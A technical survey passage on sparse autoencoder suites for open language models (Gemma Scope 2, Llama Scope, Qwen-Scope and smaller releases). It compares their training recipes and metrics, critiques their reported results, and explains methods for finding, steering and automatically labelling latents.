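The Llama Scope researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 768 latents from layers 7, 15 and 23, half from TopK dictionaries and half from ReLU ones. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o the 20 passages where it fired most strongly, and GPT-4o scored it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). Scores did not differ significantly between the two types. The researchers also checked some of the latents by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable, in line with the automatic scores.

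That 10% is probably a low estimate for ordinary use. The raters saw only the strongest examples, where a latent's meaning tends to be clearest, and a score of 2, defined as "a broad consistent theme but lacking structure", was enough for a latent to count as interpretable. All 768 latents came from the narrower dictionaries, so the figure doesn't cover the 128 wider ones. Google DeepMind's raters saw weak examples too and answered a stricter question, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which suite has more interpretable latents.

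### Why the variance scores are not comparable

Llama Scope's explained variance (EV), unlike Gemma Scope's FVU, does not subtract the average activation. He and colleagues define it as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

Averaged over tokens, its denominator equals the denominator of FVU plus an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2 + \|\bar{x}\|^2.$$

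The extra term is the squared length of the average activation. This average is the same for every token, so a dictionary can reproduce it with the decoder bias alone. A dictionary gets credit for doing so under EV but not under FVU.

Suppose the activations at a site vary around their average with a mean squared distance of 40, and the average itself has a squared length of 60. The mean squared length is then 100. If EV averages the errors and the squared lengths before dividing, the scores are as follows:

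| Reconstruction | Mean squared error | 1 − FVU | EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average activation | 40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A trained dictionary | 12 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Guessing the average activation every time captures none of the variation but still gets an EV of 0.60. The trained dictionary's reconstruction has an EV of 0.88 but scores 0.70 on the other measure. EV is higher unless the average activation is zero, and the gap depends on the site. Converting between the two scores requires the average activation and the variance at each site, which someone would have to measure by running the language model.

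Delta loss has the same definition in both papers, but it doesn't show which suite is better, because Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are different models and the two groups evaluated them on different text. A loss increase of 0.1 might not mean the same amount of damage in both models.

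## How Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope changed the recipe

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept the JumpReLU design, shuffling and normalization of the 2024 suite, but changed the loss, the training text for chat models and the kinds of dictionary offered, mostly to address known faults in earlier dictionaries. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in 2026 with a much simpler recipe, and most of its paper is about using the dictionaries in language model development.

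### Matryoshka training

Wide dictionaries suffer from feature splitting and also from feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, another latent fires on "Lily" alone, so the corresponding general latent no longer fires on that name and would miss it if used to detect female words.

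Training for sparsity encourages this. Suppose the model represents "female" by a direction $p$ and "Lily" by a direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so the activation on "Lily" is $p + c$. A dictionary with one latent for $p$ and another for $c$ needs both latents active to reconstruct this activation perfectly. If the second latent stands for $p + c$ instead, it gives the same reconstruction alone, provided the latent for $p$ stays off.

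Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, counters this by making the first part of the dictionary work on its own. The designer picks a list $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes that ends with the full width, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

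The inner sum uses only the first $m$ latents. The last term is an auxiliary loss, taken from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, that brings dead latents back into use.

In the "Lily" example, suppose the dictionary sizes are 1 and 2 and the bias is zero. If the "female" latent fires on "Lily", the one-latent reconstruction is $p$, with a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. Absorption still saves one active latent, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction loss, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty for an active latent exceeds 1. General latents tend to end up at the front of the dictionary, with specific ones behind them.

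Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents, five nested sizes and 500 million tokens of training text. They measured absorption by how often a latent for a word's first letter failed to fire on a word starting with that letter. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary without nesting. The Matryoshka dictionary used one latent per letter on average instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

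It is unclear how much of this benefit carried over to Gemma Scope 2, because McDougall and colleagues used a version of the nested loss but did not list the sizes or report absorption rates. They found that latents near the front of the dictionary fire more often, as expected, although the ordering is not strict. They list it as an open question whether Matryoshka training resolves feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the method as an incomplete fix that leaves redundant latents.

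### A penalty around a target L0

To avoid the trial and error of tuning $\lambda$, the 2024 recipe's fixed charge per active latent, Gemma Scope 2 penalizes the squared distance from a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quad}}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

McDougall and colleagues write that the factor $2/L_0^\star$ makes the gradient roughly match that of the old penalty when the number of active latents is twice the target. The printed formula does not do this. Writing $L$ for the number of active latents, its gradient is

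$$\frac{\partial}{\partial L}\left[\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,(L-L_0^\star)^2\right] = 4\lambda\left(\frac{L}{L_0^\star}-1\right),$$

which equals $4\lambda$ at twice the target, four times the old gradient. The table shows both penalties for a target of 50.

| Active latents | Old penalty | Old gradient | New penalty | New gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25λ | λ | 25λ | −2λ |
| 50 | 50λ | λ | 0 | 0 |
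| 100 | 100λ | λ | 100λ | 4λ |
| 150 | 150λ | λ | 400λ | 8λ |

At twice the target, the two penalties are equal, but their gradients differ. A factor of $1/(2L_0^\star)$ would make the gradients match there, so either the formula or the description is wrong. This doesn't affect anyone who downloads the dictionaries, but someone who copies the formula and reuses a $\lambda$ from the old recipe will get a much stronger push towards the target than described.

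As printed, the square also applies to each token separately. If half the tokens used 25 latents and half used 75, the average would be exactly 50, but the penalty would be $25\lambda$ per token. This discourages a JumpReLU dictionary from using more latents on complicated text, although the ability to do so was one of the reasons for choosing JumpReLU over TopK. Averaging the count over a batch before squaring would avoid the problem.

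### Frequently firing latents

Gemma Scope 2 adds a second penalty on latents that fire often. In a dictionary with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on about 0.02% of tokens, but some fire hundreds of times more often and tend to be harder to explain. JumpReLU training can target these latents directly. A latent's frequency is the share of tokens in a batch on which it fires, so the estimator that trains the thresholds can also supply a gradient for frequency.

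McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of this penalty to eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They checked this result for residual-stream dictionaries on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The benefit for interpretability may be small. In an automatic test on Gemma 3 1B, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used that explanation to pick out the passages where the latent fired. Frequent latents scored only slightly lower than rare ones.

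The penalty could also create a new kind of splitting. If Gemma 3 has a feature present on a quarter of tokens, no single latent can represent it under a 10% ceiling, so covering it takes at least three latents.

### Chat models and end-to-end fine-tuning

The 2024 suite barely covered instruction-tuned models. In Gemma Scope 2, every dictionary for a base model has a counterpart for the instruction-tuned version. McDougall and colleagues made these counterparts by continuing to train the base-model dictionaries on conversations. The user prompts came from the public collections OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models themselves generated the replies. Starting from the base-model dictionaries saves computation and lets users compare latents before and after instruction tuning.

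A few dictionaries also went through end-to-end fine-tuning, which addresses the gap between reconstruction error and damage to the language model's predictions. During this short extra stage, the team substituted the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, as for delta loss, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The loss combines it with the mean squared error (MSE):

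$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it calculates gradients. Because $\alpha\,\text{KL}$ is almost exactly equal to the MSE, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} \approx \text{MSE}\cdot\frac{\nabla\log\text{MSE} + \beta\,\nabla\log\text{KL}}{1+\beta}.$$

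A 1% reduction in KL therefore counts $\beta$ times as much as a 1% reduction in squared error, however large the KL or the squared error is. This lets the team use the same $\beta$ at sites with very different errors.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

If a concept stays the same across ten layers of a model, ten separate SAEs each need a latent for it, and nothing links those latents. Gemma Scope 2 includes two kinds of dictionary that can represent such a concept with a single latent.

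A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers together. The released crosscoders cover four layers of the residual stream and are "weakly causal", meaning each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream before one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and later ones. The main use for both kinds of dictionary is circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the latents of successive layers.

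Cross-layer transcoders are large because the decoder needs a separate set of directions from each layer to itself and to every later layer. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so it needs 351 sets, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. This is probably why only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders.

To save training time, McDougall and colleagues built the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. Joining the front sections of several dictionaries produced many duplicates, since latents at different layers often represented the same concept. The team therefore selected latents layer by layer, starting with the earliest. For each latent they selected, they excluded the most similar latent in each later layer, comparing the selected latent's decoder direction with the later latents' encoder directions. They then began training with a high target L0 and lowered it over 50,000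 steps. The decoder directions in one crosscoder stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that single-layer latents were a good first approximation.

The suite's transcoders also come with an optional skip connection, a linear map $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ from the MLP's input to its output. The map handles the linear part of the MLP's behavior, so the latents don't have to model it. It lowered FVU at the same L0, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using it.

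### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 at five sizes (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). "Four depths" in the table means layers 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. Transcoders come with and without the skip connection.

| Dictionaries | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | All | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
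| SAEs at three sites | Four depths | 16K, 65K, 262K; also 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders | All | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | Four depths | 16K, 65K, 262K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | Four depths together | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B only) | All together | 262K, 524K | 50, 150 |

The five model sizes have 188 layers in total. The first row alone comes to 4,512 SAEs, with three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels per layer for both versions of each model. That is about twice as many as in the entire first Gemma Scope. The biggest gain is for the 27B model, which had dictionaries at only three layers in 2024. The release also includes dictionaries trained from different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 in each four-depth and multi-layer set, so users can check whether a latent reappears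 in a second training run.

For finding latents related to a behavior, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four-depth set with 262K latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. The L0 labels are approximate, and the configuration file gives the exact value. Layer numbers should also be checked. The sample code in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B chat model requests layer 12 from the four-depth set, but for that model the set covers layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

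### Qwen-Scope's recipe and coverage

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopted none of these changes. It provides TopK SAEs for the residual stream, with an L0 of 50 or 100, trained on Alibaba's in-house pretraining text. The suite has no transcoders and no dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs, so it is less suited to tracing how one layer's output affects the next.

Qwen-Scope covers newer models. It has 544 dictionaries for seven models, arranged in 14 groups, each with one dictionary for every layer of a model. Five of the models are ordinary transformers: Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, and Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 27B. The other two, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of the many MLPs in a layer. All are base models except Qwen3.5-27B, which is instruction-tuned.

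The autoencoders for the five ordinary models have between 32,768 and 81,920 latents, always 16 times the length of the activation vector. The mixture-of-experts models have one set with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, and another with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100. Because width and L0 change together, users can't tell which one causes a difference between these sets.

During training, Deng and colleagues discarded activations with extremely large norms, but they did not give the cutoff. In Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, these activations occurred mostly on the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an independent evaluation, tested guesses of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm.

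The licenses also differ. Google DeepMind released its weights under CC-BY-4.0, which allows almost any use with attribution. Alibaba's terms prohibit using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research.

### Steering and comparing benchmarks

Deng and colleagues present four groups of applications, and the evidence for them varies widely. One is steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model runs. They give two examples. In the first, a Qwen3 model had slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt, and suppressing a strongly active latent for Chinese text kept the answer in English. In the second, they amplified a latent for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. These are selected examples, and they report no success rate and don't compare steering with simpler methods,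 such as changing the prompt.

The work on benchmarks is more systematic. Its aim is to estimate how many questions in a benchmark are redundant without running many models on it. Deng and colleagues first measured redundancy the expensive way, by testing how well random subsets of each benchmark reproduced its ranking of 26 model checkpoints. They then calculated a cheap substitute from the latents active at the last token of each question:

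$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{1}{|F(D)|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $F(D)$ is the set of latents that the whole benchmark activates, and $c_n$ is the average share of that set activated by $n$ random questions. Redundancy is high if a few questions activate most of $F(D)$ and the benchmark activates few latents for its size. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

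Part of this correlation could come from benchmark size. A large benchmark has more questions to spare when it is used to rank a fixed set of checkpoints, and $\hat{R}$ also tends to grow with $N$. Deng and colleagues point out exceptions, such as GSM8K, whose 1,319 school mathematics problems were measured as more redundant than the 3,000 questions in MMLU-Redux. They did not report how well the number of questions alone predicts redundancy, which would have been the natural baseline.

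Deng and colleagues also compared the benchmarks. About 63% of the latents activated by GSM8K were also activated by MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 10% of MATH's latents were activated by GSM8K. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the overlap in latents had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity of model scores, rising to 0.76 after controlling for general ability. The pairs are far from independent, however, because they come from only eight benchmarks. They suggest that a test suite containing MATH could safely drop GSM8K, but MATH did not activate about 37% of GSM8K's latents, which is a reason for caution.

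### Classifying and generating data

To test toxicity classification, Deng and colleagues used toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages, with 4,000 examples per language for choosing latents and 1,000 for testing. At each layer of Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, they selected up to ten latents that fired much more often on toxic texts. The classifier labeled a text toxic if any selected latent fired on any token. In English, the best layer reached an F1 score above 0.90 for both models (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Latents chosen on English text also worked fairly well for Russian and French, but less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

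Picking the best layer by its test score somewhat inflates the result. The bias is probably small, since choosing the layer from the training examples gave nearly the same scores. The lack of a comparison with an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations is a bigger weakness. Using a tenth of the examples preserved about 99% of the performance, but such a classifier might need just as few.

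Deng and colleagues also used latents to generate safety training data. They looked for safety-related latents that an existing dataset never activated, had a language model write prompts from the latents' descriptions, and kept only prompts that activated the intended latent. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target latents, which is unsurprising given that filter. As a more informative test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of safety data, each combined with the same general instruction data.

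| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without latents | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic from latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. With a small training set, the latent-based examples improved accuracy only by reducing wrongful refusals. The model answered slightly more harmful requests than with either alternative set of the same size.

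### Shaping fine-tuning

The best-controlled demonstration concerns code-switching, in which a model suddenly writes in the wrong language. Deng and colleagues found that the latent for a language becomes steadily more active in the tokens before a switch. They therefore added a term to the fine-tuning loss that discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s\in S_L}\text{ReLU}\big(\pi_s(x)-\alpha_j\big)\right]$$

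$S_L$ is the set of latents for the unwanted language $L$, $\pi_s(x)$ is the pre-activation of latent $s$ on text in another language $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its usual level on such text. The term is zero unless a latent's pre-activation exceeds $\alpha_j$. The SAE is needed only during training.

The baselines were ordinary fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method), and fine-tuning with a different penalty. The table shows the percentage of answers containing the unwanted language after training on 210,000 examples.

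| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary | With GRPO | With other penalty | With SAE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| | Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| | Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| | Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The SAE term did best in every row, but its lead over the baselines for Chinese in the larger model is too small to mean much. With 110,000 examples, it did best in five of the six comparisons, and GRPO did better on Russian in the 8B model. Deng and colleagues report some incorrect percentage reductions for GRPO. For example, they give the fall from 0.96 to 0.70 as 14% instead of 27%, which makes GRPO look less effective than it was. Scores on general benchmarks rose or fell by up to about three points.

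The last experiment targeted endless repetition during reinforcement learning. This failure is rare, so a model in training seldom produces an example to learn from. Deng and colleagues found latents that become more active as a model repeats itself, and amplified them in one of the answers sampled for each prompt to make it repetitive. The model then learned from the reward to avoid such answers. On about 10,000 test prompts, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three Qwen3 models. The experiment didn't include a control with repetitive answers from another source, such as a script that copies a sentence many times, so it doesn't show that the SAE was necessary.

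Steering could not produce better answers for the model to imitate, because it didn't help with multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent. The team had suppressed the language latents directly, but it did not do the same with the repetition latents because they also fired on harmless repetition, such as restating a question on request.

### Other suites for Qwen, Llama and newer models

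Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2's base-model dictionaries both depend on proprietary text. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, XinYang He, Wei Wang and colleagues (2026), another group that includes Alibaba researchers, instead used FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, to train JumpReLU SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Their suite covers three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream in layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model. The SAEs have widths of 16K and 65K and a target L0 of 80 or 160. The code and weights had not yet been released when the paper appeared in June 2026.

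The training text consists of web pages rather than conversations, although the models are chat models. Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries are closer to actual use in this respect. As measured by delta loss, attention dictionaries damaged Qwen3's predictions the most, whereas residual-stream dictionaries did the most damage in both Gemma suites.

XinYang He and colleagues tested whether one latent in each model could induce refusals, which they detected by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry". In the 4B model, amplifying the latent raised refusals of unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark from 69% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%. This made the model refuse more often in general, which was the stated aim, but did not make it better at recognizing harmful requests.

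OpenMOSS, the Fudan group behind Llama Scope, has extended its work to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering. *Llama Scope R1* provides SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. One SAE, for the residual stream at layer 15, has about 32,000 latents. The original Llama Scope also covers this site.

No lab appears to have released a suite on the scale of Gemma Scope 2 since July 2026. In October, Neuronpedia (2026) still featured Gemma Scope 2 as Google DeepMind's latest suite, and the SAEs it listed for newer models came mostly from individual researchers. In *Gemma 4 SAEs*, Chanin (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65K latents at layer 17 of Gemma 4 E2B, a small model in the family that followed Gemma 3.

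Other releases have covered whole models with few resources. Two undated releases, *gemma-loupe* and *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, each aim to cover every residual-stream layer of Gemma 4 E2B with 49,152 latents per layer, one using TopK and the other JumpReLU. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has a dictionary for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, each trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. That is less than a thirtieth of the tokens used in the shortest training runs of the first Gemma Scope.

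## Finding and labelling concepts with released dictionaries

A downloaded dictionary has thousands of latents and no reliable names for them. Researchers who want to learn something about the language model have to find the few latents that matter for their question. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest.
2. Encode the activations with the dictionary, and rank the latents by how much more often they fire on one set than on the other.
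3. Read the passages on which the top-ranked latents fire.
4. Change a latent's activation while the model is running, and check whether the output changes as expected.

The ranking shows only a correlation. A latent that fires on famous names might respond to fame, to common spellings or to the style of celebrity news. The intervention tests whether the latent's direction affects what the model does.

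### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) followed this procedure in *Do I Know This Entity?* to study why language models invent facts. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each one, such as a film's director. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

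For every latent $j$ in Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries, they calculated how often it fired on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference is the latent's separation score:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

The score for unknown names is the same with the sign reversed. To find latents that work for all four types of entity, they calculated the score for each type $t$ and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest:

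$$\arg\max_j\,\min_t\; s_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$$

If one latent scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on cities, and another scores 0.5 on every type, this rule picks the second. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

The best latents came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" latent fired on "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" latent fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" latent fired 53% of the time and the "known" latent 6%, so a detector based on the "unknown" latent would miss nearly half of these songs. Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether the latents merely track how predictable a token is, and found correlations below 0.07 in all three models they studied.

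The intervention experiment put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. Adding the "unknown" latent's direction to the residual stream raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity. Adding the "known" latent's direction lowered refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent player. Removing the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals.

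The removal is better evidence than the addition that the model relies on this direction, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, far outside the normal range. Ferrando and colleagues also asked about a player the model did not know, using different strengths. The model refused at strengths from 200 to 400, described him as a soccer player at 500, refused again at 600, and began several answers with stray characters at higher strengths. The main experiment used strengths between 400 and 550.

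The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the team repeated the study with Llama Scope. In Llama, adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but adding the "known" direction did not lower refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that some attention heads copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and that the "unknown" latent makes later heads attend less to the name. They compared this reduction in attention with the effects of ten random latents. It was significantly larger than the effects of nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-ranked "unknown" latent outperformed nine.

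Because the two suites cover every layer, the team could search three whole models without training a dictionary. Gemma Scope has no dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so the refusal test used directions from the base model. These directions worked in the chat model, which suggests that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had. The team also looked for signs of uncertainty in chat models just before they answered, using Gemma Scope's dictionaries for three layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a separate dictionary by Joseph Bloom for the first-generation Gemma 2B. The best latent in Bloom's dictionary distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

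### Latents with an effect that the model does not use

An intervention can change a model's output through a latent that the model does not normally use for the task. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem while studying how models choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They ranked latents by Cliff's delta, which compares how strongly a latent fires rather than how often:

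$$\delta = P(a_{\text{plural}} > a_{\text{singular}}) - P(a_{\text{plural}} < a_{\text{singular}})$$

Here $a_{\text{plural}}$ and $a_{\text{singular}}$ are a latent's activations on randomly chosen plural and singular prompts. A value of 1 or −1 means the two sets of activations don't overlap. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept latents with values above 0.7 or below −0.7. They then replaced each latent's activation with its activation on the other prompt of the pair, and measured the model's preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs.

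Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent in Pythia-70M that strongly promoted plural verbs when they activated it at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog sees". Without intervention, though, its activation depended on whether the nearer noun, "dog", was singular or plural, not the subject, "man", so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with the subject. They concluded that researchers also need to check whether a latent takes clearly different values on the two kinds of prompt being compared without intervention.

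They chose Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B as larger test cases because public suites exist for both, but they ended up training their own Matryoshka dictionaries on the models' embedding matrices, which turn tokens into the vectors that enter the first layer. Almost all the latents they found for grammatical number marked plurals, which suggests that these models treat the singular as the default. In Gemma, setting the main latent to its singular value on a plural subject closed 56% of the gap in verb preference on one set of prompts, while the reverse swap closed 26%. In Llama, the figures were 46% and 69%, so the direction with the larger effect differed between the models.

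### How automatic labels work

A person can read the top examples for ten latents, but not for millions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline that uses language models to write and test labels. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent fired. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a short description of each latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed.

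To test a label, a scoring model uses it to predict the latent's behavior on other passages. The table compares three kinds of score. The costs are for 100 passages per latent, with Llama 70B as the scoring model. The last column gives each score's rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | Task for the scoring model | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
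| Simulation | Predict how strongly the latent fires on each token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires | $676 | 0.69 |

Google DeepMind used simulation scores to evaluate Gemma Scope. Detection and fuzzing take less compute and can reveal different faults in a label. A label that names the right word but not the context can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. Scores from different pipelines may not be comparable, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to pipeline choices.

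The example passages used to write a label affect what it describes. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 latents, using 100 passages on which each latent fired and 100 on which it did not. The firing passages included ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range. Labels written from only the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out passages where the latent did not fire, but they missed many where it fired weakly. Labels written from examples across the whole range caught more of these weakly firing passages but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

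A test that also uses only the strongest examples would hide the problem. Suppose a latent fires on all kinds of bridges, but most strongly on suspension bridges, and is labelled "suspension bridges". If the label fits only the top three tenths of the firing passages and correctly rules out 95% of the non-firing ones, its accuracy in a test with equal numbers of each is $(30 + 95)/200 = 62.5\%$. If the test took its firing passages only from the top tenth, the accuracy would be $(100 + 95)/200 = 97.5\%$.

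Some latents are hard to label from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe one at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6. They therefore introduced a score for how well a label describes the effect of activating a latent. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this measure.

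Other latents fire too rarely. In a dictionary with 131K latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents never fired in the 10 million tokens when the text was split into passages of 256 tokens, compared with 5% for passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training.

Paulo and colleagues used existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, with widths of 16K and 131K, and trained their own for Llama 3.1 8B, with 262K latents. They published the labels for both models with Neuronpedia, so users can search them without running the pipeline.

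### Reading a latent from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to work out a latent's role without running any text through the model. They compared its encoder direction $e_j$ with the model's input embeddings $W_E$, and its decoder direction $d_j$ with the output matrix $W_U$, which turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token:

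$$\ell_j^{\text{in}} = W_E\,e_j, \qquad \ell_j^{\text{out}} = W_U^{\top}\,\text{Norm}(d_j)$$

Each result is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary. Tokens with high values in $\ell_j^{\text{in}}$ tend to activate the latent, and the latent makes tokens with high values in $\ell_j^{\text{out}}$ more likely. Norm is the model's final normalization step.

Liu and Deng called a latent "semantic" if its top tokens were spelled alike, had similar embeddings and stood out clearly from the rest. One such latent, in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". On average, 24% of latents per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic on the output side. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, but the ranking of layers hardly changed when they moved the cutoffs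 to the 25th or 75th percentile.

In both Gemma models, the share of latents that were semantic on the output side was highest in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while the share that were semantic on the input side started high and fell. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output, while Llama uses separate ones. Labels based on what latents make the model write would therefore miss most of what the latents in Llama's early layers do.

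Liu and Deng tested the predictions by switching off 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the text where it fired most strongly, and measuring the logit of its top token. They paired each latent with a non-semantic one that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Switching off the semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median logit change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Some effect is expected, because removing a direction aligned with a token's output vector lowers that token's logit unless later layers compensate, and the experiment shows that they generally don't compensate fully.

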